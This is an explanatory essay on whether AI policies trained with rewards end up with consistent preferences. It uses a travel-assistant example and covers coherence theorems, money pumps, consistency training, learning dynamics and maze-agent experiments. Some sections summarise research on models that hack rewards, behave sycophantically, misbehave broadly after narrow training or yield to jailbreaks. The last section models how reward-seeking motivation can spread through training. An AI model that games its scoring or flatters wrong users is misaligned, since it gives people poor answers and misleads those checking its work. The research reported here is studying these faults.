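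The developer can test for inconsistency by listing the features of a holiday that matter to customers, before looking at any answers, and then changing one feature of the prompt while keeping the rest fixed. If the change affects something on the list, the assistant can change its answer and still follow one ranking. Otherwise, the changed feature is a frame, and a different answer counts as an inconsistency.

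Dietrich and List (2013), in *Reason-Based Rationalization*, distinguish the two cases more precisely. They treat each option as a bundle of properties. Being a big apple is a property of the option itself, whereas being the last apple in the basket depends on what else is there. Polite Pauline always avoids taking the last fruit of its kind. Weak-willed William does the same unless he smells chocolate, which makes him forget his manners and take the biggest fruit. Pauline cares about the same properties every time, including some that depend on the context, whereas the context changes which properties William cares about.

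The assistant that allows for allergies resembles Pauline, because it always gives weight to health and the prompt supplies the facts. An assistant that judged cities by price in formal conversations and by weather in casual ones would resemble William. The developer's list is still needed, because being mentioned first is also a property that depends on the context, so an assistant that always follows the order would resemble Pauline too. Dietrich and List do not claim that caring about the context is always sophisticated, or that a change in which properties an agent cares about is always irrational.

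The order of the options can also be evidence about the customer's tastes rather than a frame. A customer who writes "Bangkok or Amsterdam?" may already be leaning towards Bangkok, and raters who reward the first city may be responding to that. A developer could check by having a booking website shuffle the cities before the assistant sees them. The order would then carry no information about the customer, so an assistant whose choice still depended on the order would be responding to a frame.

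### Pressure towards consistency

Even if a developer's standard counts prompt-dependent choices as inconsistent, a policy may face no pressure to give them up. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

Grace (2021) develops such a connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Coherence also depends on what goes on inside an agent, so describing its behaviour as coherent does not show that the agent is coherent. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, while the other cannot agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both couples are behaving the same way now, but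 the second will probably drive off once they agree.

Grace gives the example of a bot that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, and saves $1 by accepting a restriction to evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. Some utility function favours exactly this sequence. But if the bot in fact prefers better memberships and more money, and merely weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change, and its makers have a reason to change it. Grace expects such an agent to end up with a less conflicted version of its original preferences, and thinks it unlikely to come to prefer this exact sequence.

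Grace does not claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that people still make the choices Allais described. She also concedes a point relevant to choices that depend on the prompt. A creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is not incoherent, so it feels no internal pressure to change, though pressure can still come from outside. If an owner would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and the owner's AI pays $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together have done worse than they could have.

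A policy with a different reward ordering for each prompt is like the creature with the Tuesday prices. Training will not necessarily push it towards a single ranking. In the holiday example, training pushes it towards the cycle, because the reward favours the cycle. Pressure towards a single ranking would have to come from customers or developers who lose out as a result.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley questions an earlier step in the argument that Shah was answering. According to Thornley, no theorem shows that an agent that doesn't act as if it maximizes expected utility must use dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage identify which preferences a utility function can represent, without referring to dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

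Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. A person may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. If she were indifferent, the added dollar would make her prefer the egg. Thornley calls her attitude a preferential gap. A person with such a gap might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and lose a dollar. She can prevent this by never choosing an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. If her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which trades she will be offered, this rule never requires her to act against a preference.

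Shah replied that every theorem has assumptions and that plain-English summaries leave some of them out. He added that a simple proof does connect resisting money pumps with having no cyclic preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. In the end they agreed on the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

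Thornley's rule can't be used to defend the three-city cycle, because it assumes that strict preferences contain no cycles. It is more useful for the assistant with a bias towards defaults, whose choices rank Cardiff above Amsterdam but do not rank Bangkok against either. Suppose a customer has booked Cardiff. A prompt offers Bangkok as the default, and the assistant changes the booking to Bangkok. A later prompt offers Amsterdam as the default, and the assistant changes the booking again. The customer ends up with Amsterdam, although the assistant would choose Cardiff over Amsterdam in every frame. The rule would have prevented the change to Amsterdam, because the assistant had already turned down Cardiff. But the assistant can't follow the rule without a record of that earlier choice, and it has no such record if it answers each prompt afresh.

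## Conditions under which the best policy must be consistent

A developer who wants the travel assistant to follow one ranking of cities can keep scoring every prompt separately instead of having to train it on rankings, as long as all the scores come from a single utility function.

### One utility function behind every reward

Suppose that the reward has the form

r(x, y) = a(x) u(o) + c(x)

where o is the outcome of response y on prompt x, and u is a utility function that is the same for every prompt. The scale a(x) can be any positive number and the level c(x) any number at all, and both may vary from prompt to prompt. If the policy may answer each prompt freely, an optimal policy then makes no strict cycle on prompts that occur in training. A strict cycle is one in which at least one choice earns more than the alternative. The proof is short.

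1. On every prompt with a positive frequency, an optimal policy gives only highest-reward responses.
2. The level c(x) adds the same amount to every response on a prompt, and a(x) is positive. The highest-reward responses are therefore those whose outcomes have the highest u on the menu.
3. So if the policy chooses A when B is on the menu, u(A) ≥ u(B).
4. Suppose that it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Then u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(C) ≥ u(A), which is possible only if all three utilities are equal.
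5. In that case no choice in the cycle earns more than its alternative, so the cycle is not strict. The same argument works for cycles of any length.

This result still holds if the reward also depends on tone, as long as tone can add the same amount to a recommendation of any city on the menu. The best policy will then be as polite as possible and choose the city with the highest utility.

The guarantee applies to the policy that maximizes J, and can fail if a KL penalty is added. Suppose Amsterdam has utility 0.1, Cardiff has utility 0 and the third city has utility 0.05, with a(x) = 1 and a penalty weight of β = 0.1. The penalized optimum then multiplies the reference policy's odds of recommending Amsterdam over Cardiff by e, about 2.7. If the reference policy favors Cardiff over Amsterdam by 10 to 1, the penalized optimum still favors Cardiff by about 3.7 to 1. If the reference policy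 gives even odds for the other two pairs, the assistant's most frequent answers form a cycle even though the rewards fit a ranking.

Learned rewards may also fail to have the required form. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that reward models judging a recorded course of action against a written instruction can give the same behaviour different scores for different paraphrases of the instruction. Averaging the scores over five further paraphrases reduced this instability but did not remove it. Training one model to vary less across paraphrases made its scores steadier and more accurate, and required no extra queries when the model was used.

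### Certain outcomes and gambles

A weaker condition is enough if each response leads to one outcome with certainty. The reward for prompt x can then be g_x(u(o)), where u is the shared utility and g_x is an increasing function that may differ between prompts. An increasing function keeps outcomes in the same order, so the proof still works.

When the options include gambles, however, the best policy can choose differently on two prompts whose rewards rank the outcomes the same way. Take the traveller from the earlier example, for whom Amsterdam has utility 0, Bangkok 3/4 and Cardiff 1. The assistant can book her a week in Bangkok or a standby ticket that takes her to Cardiff with a 60% chance and to Amsterdam otherwise. On a prompt where the reward equals her utility u, Bangkok earns 0.75 and the ticket 0.6 on average, so the best policy books Bangkok. On a prompt where the reward equals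 u³, Bangkok earns only about 0.42 and the ticket still averages 0.6, so the best policy books the ticket.

The best policy must have consistent preferences when the reward for outcome o on prompt x is a(x)u(o) + c(x), with a(x) positive. The expected reward is then a(x) times the expected utility, plus c(x), so the ranking of gambles is the same for every prompt. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also implies the converse, that the reward must have this form if the ranking of all gambles is the same for every prompt. Under the theorem, only the zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, and any other kind of transformation reverses the order of some pair of gambles.

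Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, trained small models on decisions that meet this stricter condition. They drew 200 cases from 20 public datasets, such as a student who may drop out of university. They first asked the model for the probability of the event, using the evidence alone, and averaged five answers. Then they stated the costs and asked the model to act or hold back. If needless action costs c_FP and a failure to act costs c_FN, acting is best when the probability is at least

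p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

In the student's case, the penalty is 100 for needless support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, so the model should offer support whenever the probability of dropout is at least 0.091. Multiplying both penalties by ten would not change this threshold. Yamin and colleagues wrote each decision in eight framings, including insurance, betting and trading, varying how they described the payoffs but keeping the threshold the same.

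Before training, the models often acted against the probabilities they had just stated, and those probabilities shifted once costs appeared. The models were then trained by supervised learning, on target answers instead of rewards. Each target combined the model's own earlier probability with the action implied by that probability and the costs, so the same case and costs had the same target action in every framing. The trained models were substantially more coherent. The consistency comes from using one decision rule to write all the targets, since the method does not compare answers across prompts.

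### Value only at the end

An agent that acts many times has more ways to be inconsistent, because it can reach the same outcome by different routes. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, prove a theorem for a setting where time runs in steps up to a final time T, and the current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state. Each final state has a value, and nothing earlier earns any reward. Every policy would be optimal if all final states had the same value, so the theorem identifies the policies that are optimal only in that trivial case.

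Suppose the assistant plans journeys for customers who start in Paris or Rome. From either city it can send them through London or Dubai. From London it always sends them on to Amsterdam, and from Dubai it always sends them on to Bangkok. It sends customers from Paris through London and customers from Rome through Dubai.

1. Work backwards from the end. If V[S, T] is the value of final state S, the best value attainable from an earlier state is V[S, t] = max V[S′, t+1], where the maximum is over the states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step.
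2. A policy is optimal from every state exactly when it always moves to a reachable state with the highest V.
3. From Paris, the assistant chooses London when it could have chosen Dubai. If it is optimal, V[London] ≥ V[Dubai]. From Rome it makes the opposite choice, so V[Dubai] ≥ V[London]. The two must be equal.
4. An optimal policy attains the full value of every state it passes through. V[London] is therefore the value of Amsterdam, and V[Dubai] is the value of Bangkok, so the two destinations have equal value.
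5. Such equalities form chains. If the assistant also makes opposite choices between routes to Bangkok and Cardiff, all three cities must have equal value.

When the chains connect every final state, the policy can be optimal only if all final states have the same value. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If the chains leave two or more separate groups of final states, the policy's choices between groups contain no cycle, because a cycle would have merged the groups. The groups can therefore be numbered in an order that matches those choices, and the policy is optimal when these unequal numbers are used as the values of the final states.

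The paper's simplest example is a policy that never moves, although every state can be reached from every other. If this policy is optimal, each state must be at least as good as every other. By the same reasoning, an assistant that never changed a booking, even when changes were free, could be optimal only if all the cities were equally good.

A version of the theorem covers nearly optimal policies. Suppose the assistant comes within ε of the best attainable value from every starting point. Its choice from Paris shows that Amsterdam's value is at least Bangkok's minus ε, and its choice from Rome shows that Bangkok's value is at least Amsterdam's minus ε, so the two values differ by at most ε. Across a chain of k such pairs, the values can differ by up to kε. Wentworth and Lorell use this version to answer the complaint that coherence theorems apply only to perfect agents.

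Training gives a weaker guarantee because it controls the average loss, not the loss from each starting point. If the average loss is ε and the rarer starting city accounts for a share q of customers, the bound becomes ε/q. For example, if values run from 0 to 1, the average loss is 0.001 and one customer in a thousand starts in Rome, the bound is 1. That is the full range of values, so the bound rules out nothing.

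Wentworth and Lorell point out two further limits. The first is that the agent has to know which state it is in. The proof extends easily to random transitions between states, but it fails when the agent is uncertain about the current state, because assigning a value to each earlier state no longer makes sense. An assistant that has to search the web to find out whether a flight still has seats has this uncertainty. The second limit is that the agent might act to store information for later, which raises questions the theorem does not cover.

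The theorem's other limit is that it applies only when earlier steps earn no reward. If the developer can reward those steps freely, any policy is optimal for some rewards, as in Shah's construction. Rewarding the assistant for going through London from Paris and through Dubai from Rome would make its inconsistent policy optimal even if Amsterdam were much better than Bangkok. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence is nontrivial when an agent makes choices for the sake of something distant in time. The theorem also no longer rules out such inconsistency if the description of a final state includes the route taken to it. This is another form of the dispute about what counts as an outcome.

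In the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a reader objected that assigning values to outcomes assumes most of what needs to be proved, because such theorems usually have to derive the values from preferences. This objection matters less for a trained policy, since the developer supplies the values, but they must be the same for every prompt. If a week in Amsterdam earned one reward for customers from Paris and another for customers from Rome, the two groups would have separate values V, and the comparison in the third step would fail.

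### The money pump under two ways of scoring

In a money pump, an agent with cyclic preferences wastes money on fees. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses a version from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro in which the agent wastes money on taxi fares. Whether training discourages this waste depends on how the developer scores the agent's choices.

Suppose the travel assistant manages a booking for Amsterdam, and every change costs a fee of 0.1. It receives offers to swap Amsterdam for Cardiff, then Cardiff for Bangkok, then Bangkok for Amsterdam. The assistant that chooses in a cycle accepts all three. We could give each swap the reward of 1 from the holiday example, minus the fee, and give a refusal 0. Or we could score only the final booking, using one utility function u, and subtract the fees.

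| Swaps accepted before stopping | Final booking | Each choice scored separately | Final booking minus fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Amsterdam | 0 | u(Amsterdam) |
| 1 | Cardiff | 0.9 | u(Cardiff) − 0.1 |
| 2 | Bangkok | 1.8 | u(Bangkok) − 0.2 |
| 3 | Amsterdam | 2.7 | u(Amsterdam) − 0.3 |

The full circle is the best policy when each choice is scored separately, but it is exactly three fees worse than refusing every swap when the policy is scored on the final booking, whatever the utilities are. Stopping in Cardiff or Bangkok may be better than refusing if either is worth more than Amsterdam plus the fees.

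It may look as though the cure is to put all three swaps into one episode, but that is neither necessary nor sufficient. Suppose each swap is a separate episode, scored by the gain in utility minus the fee. The three scores are

u(Cardiff) − u(Amsterdam) − 0.1
u(Bangkok) − u(Cardiff) − 0.1
u(Amsterdam) − u(Bangkok) − 0.1

The pump stops working if each city has the same utility in every score. Around the full circle of swaps, each utility is then added once and subtracted once, so the utilities cancel and the scores add up to −0.3. At least one score must be negative, and an optimal policy refuses that swap. Putting all the swaps in a single long episode is not enough, because an episode that paid 1 for each swap would still reward the full circle.

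Wentworth and Lorell say their theorem involves no trades and no adversary, in reply to the common objections that nobody will try to money-pump an agent or that the agent would notice and stop. The assistant that sends customers from Paris and customers from Rome to different cities loses value on one of the two routes whenever one destination is worth more than the other, even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

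### Penalties for disagreement

Sometimes the developer cannot make the rewards fit one utility function, for instance because they come from raters who favour whichever city comes first. The alternative is to change the objective so that it compares answers to different prompts. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should do this much more often, because many faults are visible only across inputs. One of their proposals is to maximize

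J(π) + λ E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

where x₁ and x₂ are related prompts, y₁ and y₂ are the policy's answers, and λ sets the weight of the new term. In the simplest case φ is 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they do not.

The two-frame example shows how much depends on the form of the penalty. Let p₁ be the chance that the assistant recommends Amsterdam when the customer mentions Amsterdam first, and p₂ the chance when the customer mentions Bangkok first. A developer who penalizes the squared difference between them maximizes

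0.7p₁ + 0.3(1 − p₂) − λ(p₁ − p₂)²

Raising both chances by the same amount leaves the penalty unchanged and increases the reward by 0.4 times that amount, so the best policy has p₁ = 1. The remaining gap is d = 1 − p₂. The part of the objective that depends on d is 0.3d − λd², which is highest at d = 0.15/λ. Since d cannot exceed 1, the best p₂ is 0 for λ up to 0.15 and 1 − 0.15/λ for larger λ.

| λ | Best p₂ | Expected reward before the penalty |
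|---|---|---|
| 0.15 or less | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| 15 | 0.99 | 0.703 |

A weak penalty changes nothing, and no finite penalty produces complete agreement. Because the penalty squares the gap, a very small gap adds almost no penalty, while closing it still lowers reward at a rate of 0.3.

The result is different with Pres and colleagues' φ, which compares the sampled answers. When p₁ = 1, the two answers differ with probability d, so the objective contains 0.3d − λd. If λ is below 0.3, the penalty does not change the best policy. If λ is above 0.3, the best policy's two answers always agree. In both versions, the assistant settles on Amsterdam only because more customers mention it first, and the penalty does not depend on which city is better for them.

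A penalty for disagreement between frames would not remove the three-city cycle, because its three prompts offer different menus, so no single answer could be given to all of them. The developer would need a term that depends on all three answers together. If φ is −1 when the answers form a cycle and 0 otherwise, the cyclic policy scores 1 − λ and the best ranking still scores 2/3, so the ranking scores higher once λ exceeds 1/3.

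Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy a consistency term in useless ways, for example by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend keeping the ordinary objective alongside the consistency term, or limiting how far training moves the model from its starting point. They also consider it an open question when consistency makes a model more robust and when it makes the model harmfully rigid.

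### Training models to agree across paraphrases

Prompting alone may not make a model consistent. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (*Framing Matters*, 2026) tested existing prompting methods meant to make a model's reasoning more objective or stable, and found that these methods made its decisions more sensitive to framing. Several groups have therefore trained models to be consistent.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* samples four answers to each of six paraphrases of a question. An answer's reward is its average similarity to answers to the other paraphrases, measured by word overlap. To save computation, the method compares each answer with only three others. The models answer using documents that a search program retrieves, so part of the inconsistency comes from the search. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the eight-billion-parameter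 model gave consistent answers in 77.8% of comparisons before training, or 88.5% when every paraphrase came with the same documents. After training for both consistency and accuracy, these figures were 91.3% and 93.0%.

An experiment with a smaller model on the same questions separates the two parts of the reward.

| Reward used in training | Exactly correct answers | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|
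| No training | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Consistency only | 51.5% | 79.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 81.8% |

A policy that was optimal for accuracy would be consistent anyway, as with Zheng and colleagues' reordered questions. The model trained for accuracy alone was far from that optimum, and adding the consistency reward moved it closer in both accuracy and consistency. Rewarding consistency alone also raised accuracy by almost ten percentage points, even though the model had no correct answers to learn from.

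Open-ended questions are closer to the holiday example, because several answers may be equally good. For these, the only reward in training was consistency, with a small KL penalty to keep the model from exploiting it. On the ELI5 question set, consistency rose from 62.8% to 72.7%, and the share of answers that a language model judged correct rose from 74% to 78%. On Natural Questions, consistency rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, but the share judged correct fell from 61% to 59%.

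Making accurate paraphrases was difficult. A language model asked to reword a question about a person's nationality produced one about the person's ethnic background. On a third set of questions, accuracy fell from 37.0% on the originals to 27.4% on paraphrases written without access to the correct answer, but only to 36.4% when the paraphrasing model was given the answer. Rewarding a model for agreement between prompts with different meanings would train it to ignore that difference.

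*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) trains a model using a majority vote. The model answers 4 to 15 phrasings of each question, and if more than half of the answers agree, training pushes all the phrasings towards that answer. A further training term pulls the less confident phrasings towards the most confident members of the majority. The method needs no answer key because it relies on earlier evidence that errors tend to scatter while correct answers recur. Across 11 datasets, a three-billion-parameter model became more likely to give two phrasings of a question the same answer, with the rate rising from about 67% to 78%. The average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose by 8.94 points.

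The majority was a poor guide in some cases, which the averages don't show. On the first part of ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, agreement rose from 52% to 79% and F1 rose from 39 to 58. But on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85% to 87% while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

Recommendations often have no correct answer against which to check the majority. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, used GRPO to make a one-billion-parameter model's advice on jobs and investments more stable. One of their test prompts is a request for help choosing a college for a master's degree in AI, which ends with "I am a boy" in one version and "I am a girl" in the other. Training reduced the variation between such versions. However,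 their measure uses entropy to compare how much information two answers contain, and two answers can contain the same amount while recommending different things. Prabhune and colleagues still want some answers to differ, such as medical advice, which should vary with age or pregnancy.

### When models agree on the wrong answer

Another group of methods avoids the vote by choosing one version of the prompt as the standard. In bias-augmented consistency training, the model first answers a clean prompt, then learns to give the same answer when the prompt also contains an irrelevant cue, such as the user's own guess. Activation consistency training makes the model's internal activations on the two prompts alike. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares the two methods. Training on answers defended better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get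 around a model's safety training. Training on activations barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to other internal quantities, including attention weights, with competitive results.

Under these methods, the answer no longer depends on how often each frame appears. If the developer treated "Bangkok or Amsterdam" as the clean wording, the travel assistant would learn to recommend Bangkok in both frames, even though most customers mention Amsterdam first. Any error in the answer to the clean prompt would carry over to the other frame.

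In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when that answer is bad. They fine-tuned 108 models to have known faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training in 602 runs. Reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, fell in 63% of runs. Emergent misalignment, a broad tendency to misbehave after training on narrow harmful examples, fell in 72%. Sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong, fell in only 25%. Activation consistency training lowered the rate of reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 19.

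Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy grows because it is already consistent. The sycophantic models gave much the same kind of praise everywhere, whereas reward hacking took many forms. But in a control experiment that retrained models on their own most likely answers, without selecting for agreement, reward hacking still fell in 70% of runs, and sycophancy did not grow. Much of the fall in reward hacking may therefore come from the retraining and not from the pressure to agree. The growth in sycophancy also depended on the starting model, averaging 19.8 percentage points in base Llama models, which had learned only to predict text, and close to zero in versions already trained to follow instructions.

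## How learning carries preferences across prompts

The training objective scores each prompt separately, but a neural network computes all its answers from the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An update that makes Amsterdam a more likely answer to one prompt also changes the answers to other prompts, including prompts that never appear in training. This can give a policy a ranking of outcomes that the objective did not require, or cyclic preferences that were never rewarded.

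### How one update reaches other prompts

In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) derives a formula for this side effect. It describes how one small training step on an example x_u changes a network's prediction for another example, x_o.

1. The step moves each parameter a little, in proportion to how much that parameter affects the error on x_u.
2. For a small step, the change in the prediction for x_o is the movement of each parameter times the prediction's sensitivity to that parameter, added up over all parameters.
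3. Splitting these sensitivities into their parts gives

change in log p(· | x_o) ≈ −η A(x_o) K(x_o, x_u) G(x_u)

Here η is the step size, and G is the gap between the network's prediction for x_u and the target. A adjusts the effect so that the probabilities for x_o still add up to 1. K is large if the network's outputs for x_u and x_o depend on the same parameters in similar ways, and close to zero if they depend on different parameters. In a table with a separate entry for every prompt, K would be exactly zero for any two different prompts. The proof that the best policy can be found one prompt at a time assumes that, as in such a table, the policy can change at one prompt without changing at the others.

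Ren illustrates the formula with a network that learns to read handwritten digits. A step on an image of a 4 makes the network more likely to read a 9 as a 4, because it represents the two shapes similarly. The same step hardly affects its reading of a 0. These confusions build up over many steps and then fade near the end of training. The network also trains on 9s, so later steps can correct the mistake, but no step directly corrects the answer to a prompt that never comes up in training.

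Shared parameters can also make a network slower to learn an unusual answer. Ren trained a small network on artificial data in which some points had different labels from similar points. The prediction for such a point first moved towards the label of the similar points, and only later towards its own. If most of a travel assistant's rewards fitted a ranking and one rare prompt rewarded a choice against it, the assistant might likewise follow the ranking on that prompt for much of its training and go against it only near the end.

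### An answer that nobody scored

A network's internal representation can determine whether its preferences form a ranking or a cycle. In the earlier example, training rewards choosing Amsterdam over Bangkok and Bangkok over Cardiff, but no prompt offers Cardiff and Amsterdam together. Suppose the two training prompts, "Amsterdam or Bangkok?" and "Bangkok or Cardiff?", come up equally often.

Let the assistant have one adjustable score w for each city and one adjustable number b for being mentioned first. The log-odds of recommending the first city are

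w_first − w_second + s b

where s is a fixed number that measures how prominently the network represents word order. All the adjustable numbers start at zero. Each step on the first prompt raises Amsterdam's score, lowers Bangkok's by the same amount, and raises b by s times that amount. Each step on the second prompt does the same with Bangkok and Cardiff.

If the steps on each prompt add up to g, the scores are g for Amsterdam, 0 for Bangkok and −g for Cardiff, and b is 2sg. The log-odds of the rewarded answer are g + 2s²g on both training prompts, so both answers approach certainty as g grows. If a customer now asks "Cardiff or Amsterdam?", the log-odds of Cardiff are

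−g − g + 2s²g = 2g(s² − 1)

The assistant recommends Amsterdam if s is below 1, so its choices fit a ranking, and Cardiff if s is above 1, which completes a cycle. It earns the same reward in training either way. In Ren's terms, K between either training prompt and the new one is s² − 1, which is negative when the cities matter more than the word order and positive when they matter less.

### Maze agents with two objects to choose from

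Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how trained networks make choices that nobody scored. Their agents saw an eight-by-eight maze as an image and moved one square at a time. In each stage of training, the agent had to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each move that didn't reach it. Each episode used a new maze and ended after at most 200 moves, and each stage lasted three million moves.

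The objects came in three colours and four shapes. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different one of the eight red or black objects. This gave 96 agents with two stages of training, or 108 agents including the original 12.

In the tests, the maze contained two different objects. An extra colour and two extra shapes brought the number of possible objects to 24, which made 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither. They point out that the training objective did not constrain these choices, because the agents had trained to reach one object at a time. The agents could have behaved erratically or pursued whatever most resembled their latest goal.

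To check for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the scores predict choices as rewards do in the Bradley–Terry model. They divided the 276 pairs into four groups, fitted the scores to three, and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each pair of the fourth. The predictions were right for 89.73% of pairs, averaged over almost 300 agents, including others that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The average excludes pairs in which the two objects' shares differed by less than ten percentage points.

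The test is demanding in one respect, because 24 scores must account for 276 choices, and they get at least one choice wrong in every cycle. An accuracy near 90% therefore shows that a single ranking describes most of a typical agent's clear preferences, including many not used to fit the scores. It does not show that 90% of the agents had no cycles.

### What the scores miss

Brown and Young do not break down the remaining tenth. Chance is one of several possible causes. With 100 episodes per pair, an agent that was truly indifferent between the two options would still show a gap of at least ten points in more than a third of pairs, and no set of scores could predict the direction of those gaps better than a coin toss.

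Brown and Young also calculated how closely the best possible scores could match each agent's observed frequencies, including how often it reached neither object. They measured the mismatch by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The best scores left an average divergence of 0.092, compared with 0.368 for a guess that all three results are equally likely. Random variation over 100 episodes would account for only about 0.01, so chance does not explain all of the mismatch.

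Some of the mismatch must therefore come from choices that the score model cannot describe, but those choices need not be cyclic. Suppose an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and A over C, each 60% of the time. The ranking A, B, C fits these choices, but the score model does not, because it predicts that A should beat C 69% of the time. To find how many of the errors were cycles, a researcher would have to count cycles directly and allow for sampling noise.

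The experiment is also limited because Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of task, and trained each agent only once. In the training mazes without a second object, the agents could not learn different preferences for different pairs. By contrast, a travel assistant learns from comparisons, so rewards can train it to give a separate answer for each pair of cities.

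### How earlier goals persist

The agents' preferences seem to have been consistent because the agents valued features such as colour and shape. If an agent assigns fixed values to being red and being a cross, each object's total value does not depend on what else is in the maze, so the agent's choices fit a ranking. Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses of other colours to red objects of other shapes, but an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects of other shapes to diamonds of other colours.

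Brown and Young built a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. In the simplest case, with one stage of training and all values starting at zero, an object with features φ′ gains the following share of the value that the training goal φ gains:

φ′ · M φ / (φ · M φ)

M is a table, fitted to the data, of how much learning about one feature affects another. It plays much the same role as Ren's K. According to the table, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63% of the red cross's value and a red ring 25%. Training on a red diamond gives a blue diamond only 42% of the red diamond's value and a red ring 47%.

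Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross. The second stage's mazes contained no blue diamonds, so training there never penalised a preference for them. Retraining an assistant on new prompts may likewise leave its old preferences in place wherever the new prompts do not test them.

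An earlier preference could also block a new one. Agents that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses far less than agents trained only on the red cross. In the model, the first stage already gives the red cross 42% of the value it needs, so the agent has less left to learn about crosses. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably when the two goals shared a feature. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

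Across all the agents, including the first training stage improved the model's fit much more than including the order of the stages. The model's average mismatch with the observed choices was 0.151, compared with 0.204 for a version that ignored the first stage and 0.153 for a version that included both stages but ignored their order. So two policies that perform equally well on their latest task can have different preferences because of what they learned before.

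### One general motivation or many

Features explain the maze agents' choices well, but a more capable system could earn the same reward for very different reasons. *Physics of RL*, an essay that models reinforcement learning mathematically, starts from a hypothesis called the behavioral selection model, which holds that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever patterns of computation in a network tend to go with high reward. Some of these patterns work like motivations, in that they favour actions that the network's own computations predict will lead to a particular result. This describes how the network behaves and does not require any part of it to resemble a human desire.

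The three holiday questions with the cyclic reward show why training may not determine which motivation a policy has. One assistant might have a single general motivation, to work out what the raters will reward and then recommend it. Another might have a separate habit for each question. Both earn the maximum reward on every prompt, so training on these prompts alone favors neither.

Arguably, training on many tasks favours the general motivation over separate habits. When a new kind of prompt appears, an assistant with only separate habits may have none that applies. If the same network can also work out what the raters want, that computation will produce the rewarded answer, and training will strengthen it. Each new kind of prompt strengthens it again, whereas a habit is strengthened only by the prompts it fits. Language models learn general patterns of text for a similar reason, since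 a general pattern helps predict many passages and a memorized passage helps predict only one.

The argument depends on training being varied enough. A developer might use only a few kinds of reward, such as a reward model for conversation and a set of automatic tests for code. A policy with a separate motivation for each kind could then earn all or nearly all of the available reward, and new prompts of the same kinds would put no pressure on it to combine those motivations. *Physics of RL* also acknowledges that, in the extreme case, a network could memorize a good action for every training environment.

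Even if learning favors the general motivation, the policy may not rank outcomes consistently. The assistant that always works out what the raters will reward has one aim, but pursuing it makes its choices among the three cities form a cycle.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* uses the term "reward-seeking" for attempts at a task in which the model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that reasoning. All other attempts rely on what the essay calls local skill. If a share p of the attempts are reward-seeking, the expected reward in one environment is

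p × R + (1 − p) × L

where R is the average reward of reward-seeking attempts and L is that of the others. Suppose p starts at 0.01, R at 0.6 and L at 0.4. Training raises p, because reward-seeking attempts earn more. But 99% of the practice goes to local skill, so L may rise quickly. If L catches up with R before p has grown much, the advantage disappears and reward-seeking stays rare.

When a policy trains on many environments, each added environment helps reward-seeking catch up if reasoning about reward in one makes it more frequent and more successful in others, while local skills carry over poorly. In the simulations, reward-seeking could then win even from a very low starting share, given enough different environments. The lower the starting share, the more environments it took, and the relation was close to a straight line on log-log axes.

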